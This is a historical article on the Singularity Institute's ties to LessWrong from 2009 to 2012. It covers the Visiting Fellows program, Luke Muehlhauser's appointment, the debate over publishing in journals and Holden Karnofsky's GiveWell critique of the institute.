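# The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the 2013 change of name to MIRI

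## Why an AI institute started a blog about rationality

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that works on keeping very capable artificial intelligence safe for humanity. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) until 30 January 2013. LessWrong is a community blog on human rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, started in early 2009. Over the next four years the institute housed LessWrong readers as volunteers, made one of them executive director and raised money from others. It then sold its annual conference, changed its name and narrowed its work to mathematics. Much of the record of those years consists of the institute's own statements and comments by staff, supporters and critics on the blog.

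### The institute before the blog

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The institute told the US tax authorities that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which draws on tax filings and archived web pages.

A self-improving AI could rewrite its own code. Each improvement could make it better at finding the next, so its abilities might soon far exceed any human's. Yudkowsky called this an intelligence explosion, or the Singularity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features he thought a benevolent AI, or in his term a "Friendly" one, would need. The hard part was to give a program goals that would stay good for people while it changed everything else about itself.

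Timelines dates his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. By February 2009 he was warning that humans should expect to lose if something more powerful than them arrived without sharing their values, and that an AI that missed even one dimension of those values could destroy nearly everything worthwhile about the future. He also thought that a correctly designed AI could make the future far better than the past, and that building one, though dangerous, was the safest course available. The institute therefore intended to build AI despite its worries about it.

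The institute was tiny for such a plan. It began taking donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status, and relied on gifts from individuals. An early project, a programming language called Flare, started in 2001 and was cancelled in 2003. In 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that winter the technology investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of other people's donations. Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, went through the tax filings as an outsider deciding whether to donate. For 2007 he found $323,000 from three people: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. He had expected a broad base of small donors, but found that the institute relied heavily on a few large ones and had too few assets to cover a year's spending.

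The institute's most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, a public conference it launched in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's name caused lasting confusion. He had made "the Singularity" famous as the end point of a long acceleration across all technologies, a broader and more optimistic idea than Yudkowsky's. Outsiders also confused the institute, which studied what a self-improving AI would want, with Singularity University, a separate organization that Kurzweil co-founded with Peter Diamandis and that teaches courses on fast-moving technologies. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that a 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because the interviewer had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. In the comments under *And Say No More of It*, a February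 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky complained of "mutant alternate versions" of the Singularity and wrote that the institute might have to change its name, though nobody had yet come up with a good one.

### From programmers to readers

On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the far future. According to Timelines' summary, he wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality that would catch such programmers' attention. The institute appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director within a year, but had more trouble finding the programmers.

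Yudkowsky had first tried to recruit programmers directly. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes his early recruiting essay, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" (a seed AI is the first program in the chain of self-improvement), which describes what "any decent True Hacker" should be able to understand. A machine learning researcher had brought the essay up as plainly the work of a crank, and the post's writer at first took it for a parody. One researcher's distaste years later is weak evidence of how programmers received the essay when it was new, but Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2009 that he had spent years trying to launch a Singularity movement and "it just wasn't getting traction". A LessWrong commenter, defending the institute's meager output over its first ten years, likewise said that Yudkowsky took to blogging because he could not interest qualified people in research on Friendly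 AI.

The blogging began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. There Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, a long series of essays on how people reason, how they go wrong and how probability theory can correct them. He wrote about thirty posts in January 2009 alone. Yudkowsky's *Rationality* later collected the essays in edited form. LessWrong started with these essays as its initial content. Timelines dates the site's launch to February 2009, while the EA Forum dates it to early March. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences that April.

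From 2007, the institute still listed developing a safe, self-modifying AI as an aim in its tax filings, but it added a second, to "foster the creation of a research community". Unlike a programming language, a blog could help it do that.

Yudkowsky thought the community should study rationality as well as computer science because of what a self-improving AI would require. He argued that nobody should run one before the theory behind it was complete, because a mistake might be impossible to undo. Developing the theory would take people who were good at mathematics and who also accepted at gut level that a mind is a physical mechanism, so nothing makes a clever mind kind by default. They would need steady funding, which would require a public that took the problem seriously. No experiment would show people along the way that they were fooling themselves, so they would have to catch their own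 errors, a skill Yudkowsky thought could be taught.

Yudkowsky used himself as a cautionary example. In a passage that readers quote under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realizing that he had failed to revise his plans for six years, and that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to do the work. He made the general argument at the 2009 Summit, in a talk on cognitive biases and giant risks. One of his examples was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable when it has more details, although every added detail makes it less probable. This applies to forecasts about AI, which tend to be detailed stories. The New Atlantis's reporter, who was in the hall, called the example ridiculous, arguing that "plausible" and "probable" mean different things.

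A more damaging criticism came from a reader named Kennaway, in the comments of February 2009. Kennaway would have started coding at once and worried about Friendliness only when something worked well enough for it to matter. Kennaway argued that working out the whole theory first replaces a hard problem with an easy one, since people can keep producing theories of AI without producing any AI. Yudkowsky answered that plenty of researchers had already tried writing programs to see what happened, without getting human-level intelligence. Kennaway agreed, but replied that the failure of one method does not show that its opposite will succeed. Much of the recruiting plan depended on who was right. If Kennaway was, the institute needed experienced engineers, and a blog about biases was an odd place to look for them.

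In December 2009, readers objected on LessWrong that a serious project would recruit from Google or Intel rather than from amateurs. One commenter argued that Google had its pick of the most talented young programmers and gave them unusual freedom, so it might be more likely to take up general AI, assemble a team and succeed than the institute was to assemble a team and succeed. The counterargument was that hardly anyone at such companies worked on the problem, because the research was risky and unfashionable and few people had thought through what it would lead to, though a blog could at least find those who had.

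The blog could not guarantee that the people it attracted were qualified. An 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school replied to the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, the institute's invitation that December to its residential program. The reader had only just realized that people at the institute treated the danger as real, and asked which skills to learn to be useful. Recruitment was working as intended, but the institute was still a long way from having a research team. Under the question *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, a commenter later acknowledged that nobody on the institute's staff had a PhD, and explained that Yudkowsky had spent several years on the blogs and his book partly to recruit a more substantial team. A reader retorted that all this writing had apparently not produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher. Another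 comment in the exchange mentioned growing interest from very talented people in mathematics and computer science, which is encouraging but much harder to count.

### Two months of silence

LessWrong at first banned discussion of the subject its founder cared about most. Its "About" page asked users not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) until the end of April 2009, to prevent "topic drift" while the site was getting established. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, users soon joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and sometimes "The Institute that Must Not be Named". They also enforced the rule. When one user listed several disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI, another replied that the thread should not continue until May. Others proposed a sister site for AI, or labels that would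 let readers hide the topic.

Yudkowsky had given his reasons in *And Say No More of It*. The least important was topic drift. He admitted that he had lately written too much about the Singularity, mainly because he had wanted to say it for years, and he did not want a forum for a general audience to shrink to one interest. His main worry was that Friendly AI was bad for people's enthusiasm. Someone handing out flyers for human rationality ought to be keener if the flyers might also help a Friendly AI project, since that is one more reason to hand them out. Yudkowsky observed that the opposite happens in practice, because the preliminary chores look dull next to the thought of building the AI itself and nobody wants to do them.

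He also thought that research gives supporters too little to do. He gave the example of a lawyer who volunteers for an hour in a soup kitchen. The lawyer would do more good by working that hour at the law firm and donating the pay, but people who help in person stay involved and give more later. Friendly AI research could not offer supporters this kind of work, but a rationality movement could, through meetings, magazines and campaigns to get biases taught in classrooms.

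In the same post, Yudkowsky openly described recruiting as one of his simpler motives: "First, produce rationalists", and then try to recruit some of them. He wrote that a person with an ulterior motive must serve the open purpose faithfully and accept that most of the rationalists produced this way will never join. He also wrote that Friendly AI should be one cause among several on the site, and that users should vote down anyone who kept steering conversations toward their own cause.

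A commenter argued that nobody can fully serve one goal while making choices for the sake of another. Yudkowsky replied that this objection assumes perfect reasoners. He seems to have meant that, with ordinary people, pushing hard for recruits is a poor way to get them.

On this reading, the ban and the recruiting were parts of one plan. In its list of accomplishments for 2009, quoted in Timelines, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and added that many of its Visiting Fellows had first discovered the institute there. Yudkowsky had announced this purpose before the site opened, so the institute can hardly be accused of hiding it. According to the LessWrong discussion *SIAI Fundraising*, the institute's 2009 tax filing listed the completed Sequences as a program accomplishment, beside the Summit and the Visiting Fellows, with $83,934 in expenses. Yudkowsky said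 he had received only his standard salary that year, and guessed that somebody had entered it as the cost of the Sequences.

Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that other causes would be welcome to recruit on LessWrong. A later commenter under *And Say No More of It* argued that the site needed to separate from the institute at some stage. Someone suggested inviting other causes to recruit there instead, and then asked why none had come.

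### Money from readers

The matching drive by Thiel, the institute's largest early backer, ended months before Overcoming Bias existed, so the blogs did not bring him in. Donations from readers came later. In one documented case, Reinhart had pledged only enough to send one person to a rationality camp, but decided to give more after a discussion on LessWrong led him to the tax filings. He also urged other donors to post their reasons on the site, so that nobody would feel they were giving alone.

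Fiction had the clearest effect on donations. On 28 February 2010 Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. It ran until March 2015 and reached many people who would never have read an essay on probability. The institute later asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and Timelines reports that four named the story.

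## The Visiting Fellows program, 2009 to 2011

The institute was bringing volunteers to the Bay Area before LessWrong existed. It ran a summer intern program in 2008, while Yudkowsky was still writing on Overcoming Bias. One intern later called it fun and very educational, and another came back the next year. By summer 2009 the institute could recruit from LessWrong, and fifteen of the new blog's readers shared a big house in Santa Clara that summer and worked on projects for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In December, Anna Salamon, who ran the program at first, wrote in the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that working with this crowd had felt like learning to think.

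Mike Blume, a doctoral student in particle physics at Santa Barbara, was among the fifteen. Kaj Sotala, a later fellow who kept an online diary as xuenay, interviewed him in *Travel diary, days 38-47* (2010). Blume had found Yudkowsky's essays through links on Reddit. He still considered himself a Christian then, and the essays on self-deception persuaded him that he had been putting off a conclusion he had already reached. When LessWrong opened, he started posting there and became one of its higher-ranked authors.

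While passing through Santa Barbara, Salamon proposed a meetup for readers. The next day she argued to Blume that, with billions of lives at stake, even one chance in a thousand of changing the outcome was like saving millions of lives for certain. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara. Salamon's arithmetic is sound, but her argument depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, and neither of them could measure how much one more volunteer would change the odds.

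### Recruiting by blog post

In December 2009 Salamon opened the program to applicants all year round. She required the ability to get things done, a serious wish to be rational and a passion for reducing existential risk. She also welcomed management experience (for example, in a large organization), social skills, "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", a record of academic publishing, web programming skills and a legal background. She wanted some people who differed from the typical LessWrong reader and might notice what the others were missing.

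Candidates applied by sending one email explaining why they were interested and what evidence they had of their skills. The institute paid for room and board, and for airfare if a fellow needed it, but offered no other stipend.

Salamon aimed much of the call at people who doubted themselves. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had not contacted the institute for fear of not being "good enough", and that timidity of that kind "destroys the world, by failing to save it". She urged readers to apply anyway and let the institute decide, because reading an extra application took little effort and missing a capable applicant would be a serious loss. One applicant recalled in 2011 that it had taken several months and some pestering to learn that the program did not need him, and Salamon apologized for not having told rejected applicants sooner.

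Salamon added a note in March 2010 that applications were still open, and in May she posted *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). Stays could now last from a week to three months, with flights, room and board covered. The new list of traits began with start-up experience and included "an open heart" and a tendency to win math competitions. A commenter who had taught high school students questioned the last trait, saying that many competition winners tackle only problems they are confident they can solve. The worry was fair, because the institute's central problem had no known solution.

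LessWrong's voting system helped the recruiting. Several readers commented only that they had sent an email, and others gave them karma, the points that users award one another by voting. One commenter thought the site was using karma to encourage people to apply just in case. Another had assumed that an upvote meant the institute could use that particular person and had voted accordingly, but admitted being a poor judge of whom it wanted.

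The May call also drew a more basic objection. Salamon had described the institute's task as the most important in the world, and a commenter asked why it was confident that it could improve the future, and that this outweighed any good the same resources could do now. The reply was that nobody could guarantee success, but that a good outcome would be blind luck unless somebody took responsibility, and no one else came close to doing so. The commenter then read the institute's introduction and conceded having misunderstood its aims, but remained unconvinced.

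### Life and work in the house

Salamon's first list of projects included decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and anthropic inference, which concerns what observers can conclude from their own existence. She called these "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Decision theory was relevant to the institute's old problem of keeping a self-improving AI's goals stable. Other fellows later wrote papers on questions such as how quickly an AI might improve itself and what goals it was likely to have.

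Much of the list was less technical. Fellows edited and publicized the Uncertain Future, a website where visitors enter their own probabilities for various events and the software calculates what those imply about when advanced AI will arrive. They could also improve the LessWrong wiki or write posts for the blog, which had supplied the volunteers. One visitor wrote a LessWrong post during a two-week stay and valued being around people who considered that a good use of time.

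A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of vacation at the house in 2009 and worked on the Singularity Summit's website, the Uncertain Future and several papers. Another fellow, who came for a month around the time of a Summit, taught someone to program in C, proofread, and helped with a grant application to the National Science Foundation. This fellow also drafted a paper on Goodhart's Law, a rule from economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. In the paper, the fellow argued that AIs would run into a version of the law, especially as they grew more powerful.

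Blume helped with a paper, but decided that others in the house were much more productive writers and took on technical support instead. He set up an internal copy of LessWrong for discussing projects and a private network for people working elsewhere. When he arrived, there was one car, with a manual gearbox, and only Salamon could drive it, so he got his license at 24. He told Sotala that he liked cooking for ten and that there were interesting conversations at all hours.

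Sotala wrote that fellows were basically free to do whatever they wanted, and that he and some others found this hard at first, though he had grown to prefer it. According to the two-week visitor, Yudkowsky was not involved in the program. But he came to the house in 2010 looking for help with his book on rationality, because he wrote slowly without the steady feedback he got from blogging. With Sotala beside him, he broke his daily record for words written.

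### What it cost

In late 2010 the institute moved the program from Santa Clara to Berkeley. By then Jasen Murray was running it. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Murray and others about the institute's work and finances. They told him the program cost about $15,000 a month and had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations".

At that rate the program cost $180,000 a year, more than a third of the roughly $500,000 the institute was spending. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. If the program had cost as much all along, fellows and the people they brought in would have had to give nearly $180,000 of the remaining $250,000 to $450,000. That is possible, but Karnofsky recorded no breakdown of the donations behind the claim. Also, someone keen enough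 to move into the house might have donated without moving in.

Karnofsky's notes, which he and the institute agreed to treat as rough on financial matters, give two inconsistent accounts of pay. In one, all the fellows and Murray received $1,500 a month plus room and board. In the other, only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received the money, and the others got just room and board. The second is more plausible because it matches the terms in Salamon's calls, and because the notes describe de Blanc and Rayhawk separately from the fellows, as researchers preparing work for an AI conference.

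In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's public critique of the institute. He argued that many overdue improvements had never depended on more money, since proper bookkeeping and staff management, for example, cost less than some things the institute had already paid for, such as downtown Berkeley apartments for the later fellows.

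### Managers or karma

Commenters in the same discussion also disputed what the program had been for. When readers asked why the institute had taken so long to adopt ordinary nonprofit practices, an insider who remembered Salamon's time in charge replied that Salamon had read beginners' books on management and productivity and practiced what they taught, but had not thought to look for one on running a nonprofit. The insider added that the program's main purpose had been to introduce people to the institute's ideas and develop them into useful roles, "including replacing existing management". According to the insider, everyone there knew that somebody else could do their job better and wished they could persuade such a person to take it.

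Someone who had offered to help run the institute disagreed, and suspected that the insider had assigned the program that purpose in hindsight, after Muehlhauser's rise. The critic cited the program's internal points system. Fellows earned points for LessWrong karma and conference papers, but none for improving the organization or rising into management, and none for administrative work beyond cleaning the house and giving people rides. The critic had also been told that someone "too competent" should start another business rather than waste time working directly for the institute.

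The points system is good evidence of what the program rewarded, but it came late. About six weeks after arriving in early April 2010, Sotala described it in his interview with Blume as a recent development, so the first summer's fellows had worked without it. Blume had not used it, but thought it a good way to let people choose their own projects while telling them which were most valuable. There is some support for the insider in Salamon's first call, which listed management experience first among the extras.

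Still, nobody seems to have described replacing the management as a goal while the program was running. Blume thought the program was meant to make people more capable and to start a community that would keep working on existential risk. In the February 2011 interview, the institute described it mostly as a way to bring in interesting people for a few months. The insider was probably right that the institute hoped to find people for useful roles, but by mid-2010 it was also awarding its fellows points for writing.

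### Boot camp

Murray told Karnofsky that the program in its existing form would end in March 2011. Its replacement, *Rationality Boot Camp*, would keep participants in Berkeley for ten weeks from early June, with room, board and airfare paid. They would rise, meditate, attend lectures and exercise together six days a week. They would learn to draw to practice noticing details, and would practice social courage by making requests they expected people to refuse. The organizers also promised to compare training methods by experiment and track the results, to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training".

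A LessWrong user named Vaniver calculated that, at eleven hours a day, the schedule came to 660 hours, about as long as the US Army's basic training. Vaniver advised starting with a week or two, since short camps would expose practical problems and let the organizers compare formats. Others could not give up a summer.

The institute then added a one-week minicamp, from 28 May to 4 June, partly because of this demand and partly because the house it had rented came with a free week. It received 112 applications for just over twenty places. Participants paid for their travel to Berkeley, though some could get help with flights, and the institute covered all other costs. It planned eight three-hour sessions on rationality, five on social effectiveness and three on existential risk. The two events were only days apart, so the minicamp could hardly serve as the trial run Vaniver had in mind.

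A participant in the longer camp reviewed its opening sessions in *The first four days* (2011). In one game, players guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, heard one another's reasoning and guessed again, so they could feel what it is like to change their minds on evidence. The participant seemed to be adjusting too little and thought others were adjusting too much, but wrote that "we didn't keep proper records, which was probably a mistake". A session on "non-violent communication" made strong claims based on little published research. The participant enjoyed living with ten other bright people and expected to benefit from the summer, but was not yet convinced that much of the benefit would come from the lessons.

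Salamon replied that it is hard to learn a skill while wondering whether the exercise is silly, and suggested trying things first and judging them afterwards. Another commenter warned that expecting the exercises to fail could make them fail. Both points are reasonable advice to a student, but they make independent measurement more important, because participants who have committed to an exercise will find it hard to judge. One reader had anticipated this problem when the camp was announced, and urged all participants to write about the camp, including those it had not helped. The organizers had promised an internal postmortem and expected to publish most of it. Without published results, outsiders had only the impressions of people who chose to write, such as this blogger after four days.

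### Where they went

The same limit applies to the fellows' careers, since those who stayed close to the institute or wrote about it are much easier to trace. Blume gave up his doctorate and looked for work as a software developer, hoping to earn enough to feed and house two or three full-time interns. The two-week visitor also planned to succeed in another field and donate. One of the 2009 interns was back at the house by that winter, writing academic papers as a volunteer. Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that Murray resigned at the end of summer 2011 to start a business related to his interest in making people more effective.

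The institute hired several people who had begun as volunteers. Louie Helm, who was taking over Blume's technical duties in spring 2010, became director of development in September 2011. Muehlhauser came to the Bay Area in April 2011, just after the date Murray had given for the program's end, but considered himself a former unpaid Visiting Fellow. He had assumed he was not special enough to apply even for an unpaid position, until Helm called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply.

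## Luke Muehlhauser's appointment and the criticism from GiveWell

Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in November 2011, within nine months of first contacting it. He had been writing for LessWrong before he arrived as a fellow in April, and the institute hired him as a researcher in September. One LessWrong reader remembered an early exchange on the site in which Muehlhauser earnestly offered his help and Yudkowsky brushed him off.

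The institute needed a new head because its president, Michael Vassar, was starting a personalized medicine company. Vassar kept the title and continued making contacts for the institute but gave up his salary, which Muehlhauser said was Vassar's own idea. Muehlhauser had no management experience and was wary of the job. A LessWrong commenter wrote that hardly any established organization would have handed control to an untrained intern with no outside reputation, but that the institute was right to do so. Another reader asked whether the appointment would look bad. Muehlhauser answered that people at the institute did not have to "pay their dues", and that its leaders would put anyone hard-working and committed where they could do the most good.

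### A first plan, eleven years in

One of Muehlhauser's first projects as an intern was the institute's first strategic plan. He spent over a hundred hours on it with the rest of the staff, the board ratified it, and the institute published it on 26 August 2011.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has three parts: solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, gathering people and money, and making the organization work better. LessWrong, which by then had over 100,000 unique visitors a month, is part of the second. The institute intended to cultivate the site "as a resource for Singularity Institute" by recruiting supporters there, working on research problems with its users and publishing enough posts to keep it active. The institute called the rationality community a critical source of funding and talent.

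The third part shows that the institute lacked much ordinary administration. It planned to publish its tax filings and audited accounts, adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, write job descriptions and have employees keep work logs. It also wanted lines of credit because it kept running short of cash when it had to make payroll or rent event space.

The plan also called for another organization to take over rationality training, so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. A commenter on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the LessWrong post announcing the plan, asked why the same reasoning did not apply to the Singularity Summit. The plan treated the Summit as a growing source of income, but the institute sold it the following year.

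Muehlhauser became executive director on 6 November and within hours asked LessWrong users to send him questions. He answered some of them in a video that December. He said he was doing so because transparency and communication mattered, which fits the plan he had just helped to write. His promotion had left the institute with one fewer researcher, and in the video he repeatedly asked for people who could turn existing ideas into papers. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written".

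### The argument over journals

Muehlhauser had the most trouble with the question about the institute's lack of rigor. He first took it to be about academic journals, which he had already changed his mind about. In March 2011, before he was an intern, he had urged the institute to publish in them. He thought that papers would impress some donors, make the institute more credible, save it from answering the same questions repeatedly and help other researchers contribute.

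A month later, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011), he listed the opposing arguments. Work that Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had put on their own websites seemed to have had more influence than journal articles. Articles were expensive to produce, and reviewers disliked unfamiliar ideas. The institute could also work through established academics. In the video he added that journals took between four months and two years to publish a paper, and that authors spent dozens of hours on minor revisions instead of doing new research.

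Muehlhauser's main example was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers then announced he was confident they had solved a harder problem that included the original as a special case. Muehlhauser said LessWrong users had done something similar, though more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory.

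Academics among the readers defended peer review. One wrote that reviewers' criticisms usually turn a pretty good paper into a really good one, and that people outside a narrow specialty need some sign that the author has not misrepresented earlier work. Another reader cited Grigori Perelman as a counterexample, because he posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online without submitting it to a journal. But Perelman was an exception, and other mathematicians could check his proof.

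The same is true of the Polymath Project, where anyone could read all 800 comments, including the mistakes. It is a good argument for working outside journals, but it doesn't excuse leaving research unwritten. A reader responding to the video made this complaint, asking where the progress was if the institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics and computer science. Even a public draft would let outsiders assess the work, and without one they might reasonably suspect that it lacked rigor.

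Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more." He said he talked almost non-stop inside the institute about the need to publish, and that the lack of published research was probably many people's real reason for not supporting the institute. Others saw a further obstacle in Yudkowsky's reluctance to release work that might help someone build a dangerous AI. One reader said the institute needed evidence to attract funders and researchers but might consider the best evidence too dangerous to show. Muehlhauser thought plenty of research could be done in the open. By July 2012 he reported more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined, so in practice he had moved partway back toward his position of March 2011.

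### Why GiveWell would not recommend the institute

GiveWell's followers kept asking it about the institute. A post on GiveWell's blog (June 2010) called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. In May 2012 he published his full assessment only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

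Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money from the institute. He thought it should have some funding, but that giving it less would probably serve its mission better. People who cared about existential risk could put their donations in a fund reserved for that cause until a better organization appeared.

About half of the post is about AI itself. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make a superintelligent AI safe by theory alone. Even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He preferred what he called tools, such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would carry out the plan itself. He thought the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and was therefore encouraging people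 to build the more dangerous kind. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool would have hidden dangers too, and that its designers would need much the same expertise as designers of a safe agent. In July, Muehlhauser (2012) added in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated part of this argument. He expected that a team reckless enough to launch an agent for power would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, and he saw security against such people as the remedy. Muehlhauser's reply makes a good case that tools would not remove the danger, but it does not explain why the seventh team would use the institute's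 research.

### Judging the organization

Karnofsky's first organizational complaint followed from that debate. He had read most of what the institute had published without finding a clear response to his objections, which he considered a bad sign in a group that wanted to raise awareness of AI risk. Yudkowsky protested that every critic had a different "obvious" solution. Kurzweil's was merging humans with machines, and the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI for three and a half pages without mentioning tools. That is a fair defense against the charge of ignoring one particular idea, but Muehlhauser accepted the broader charge that the institute's arguments were often vague. He quoted a writer who had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson and ended up with very little, even after guessing how to fill the gaps.

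Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive endorsers. After watching both speak at the Summit, he suspected they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect transparency and strong institutions to provide safety. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get any. One LessWrong commenter thought it counted in the institute's favor that such people gave money despite disagreeing with its arguments. But they may have donated only because they liked the conference, a possibility Karnofsky had already raised.

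He also wanted the institute to test its abilities outside its own circle, for example by developing a harmless commercial product. He welcomed the strategic plan but found its goals either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser answered that commercial projects would distract from the mission, and that nobody can get quick feedback on a forecast about the next thirty years. Six days later he published a review of each goal in the plan, reporting that the institute had a donor database and staff work logs, but had done little to estimate the level of AI risk and still had no audited accounts. The review offered more accountability than the institute had before, though it was a better measure of administration than of research.

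Karnofsky's most pointed criticism was that staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they reasoned better than other people. He had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with most of what he read, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not prove that the writer can play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. He worried that people who were sure of their own rationality would dismiss critics as irrational and hire only those who already agreed with them.

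Muehlhauser replied that psychologists use "rationality" more narrowly, for something that only weakly predicts success. He still thought the institute's people were more rational than most, but admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development at many times in the past". This seems as clear a concession as Karnofsky could have asked for. The weak link between rationality and success is a reasonable defense for one unlucky person, but less so for an organization that offered to teach rationality.

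Finally, Karnofsky thought the staff spent most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, none of which advanced the theory of Friendly AI or reached the people most likely to build AI. In his notes from 2011, he had recorded an even less related project, Vassar's plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

Muehlhauser called this criticism easy to answer. He said a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a community large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had concentrated on "movement-building", its term for gathering supporters, donors and potential researchers. He cited LessWrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, which he credited with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the summer 2011 fundraising drive. His answer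 is consistent with what Yudkowsky had written when he started the blog. But he set a target only for the money, and without some idea of how large the community needed to be, the institute could have gone on recruiting indefinitely.

### The theft and the missing basics

In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky considered this a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and complained that he had seen no satisfactory public explanation. Muehlhauser replied that two former employees had taken the money. Earlier in 2012 the institute had won stipulated judgments (court orders that both sides agree to) requiring them to repay all of it, and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. The institute now had fewer bank accounts, and at least three staff members and an outside treasurer checked them regularly. These new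 controls were sensible, but Muehlhauser did not explain how the theft had happened.

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed that its complaints about the institute's past competence were generally correct. In a comment on the post, he went further than Karnofsky, reporting that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisors, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He wrote that the donor database, strategic plan, expense tracking and proper bookkeeping were all "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". He blamed "a gap in general rationality".

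Yudkowsky had argued that the improvements depended on better funding, and Muehlhauser took this to mean money had been the whole problem. Yudkowsky then clarified, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He had hoped others could run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either. Donations had kept the institute going long enough to take risks, such as paying Muehlhauser to stay before anyone knew he would become executive director. A reader thought it would be more accurate to thank donors for funding the institute until it "stumbled across" competent managers.

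People who knew other charities were less shocked. The blogger David Gerard (2012) quoted Muehlhauser's comment and wrote that anyone who had dealt with a badly run charity would recognize the feeling. A LessWrong commenter had seen Wikimedia organizations take years to develop from a group of founders into a professionally run body, and considered the institute quite normal. This comparison makes the institute's early disorder more forgivable, but it also supports Karnofsky's doubt that the staff were unusually rational.

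Karnofsky's post became the highest-voted in LessWrong's history, ahead of anything by Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser's reply gave a long list of reforms, but one reader pointed out that most were the kind of basic achievement Karnofsky had already found inadequate. Another answered that problems already fixed are better evidence than promises. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012) reposted the organizational criticisms for separate discussion. One reader there thought they merely summarized what many LessWrong users already believed. Another, having mostly heard on the site that donating was a good idea, said the criticisms had been very persuasive.

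### A separate home for rationality training

The institute later met one of Karnofsky's complaints by moving its rationality training to a new organization, but the move was already in the August 2011 plan, almost nine months before his post. In the December video, Muehlhauser said that staff were calling the future group "Rationality Org" and that Yudkowsky was helping to set it up and would return to full-time AI work once it was running. Karnofsky mentioned in his post that the separation was under way.

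The new organization became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). By July 2012 it had tax-exempt status and was running retreats. Muehlhauser called its creation perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done that year, and enjoyed building an organization with proper procedures from the start. He helped launch it partly because he thought the institute's staff needed to become more rational themselves.

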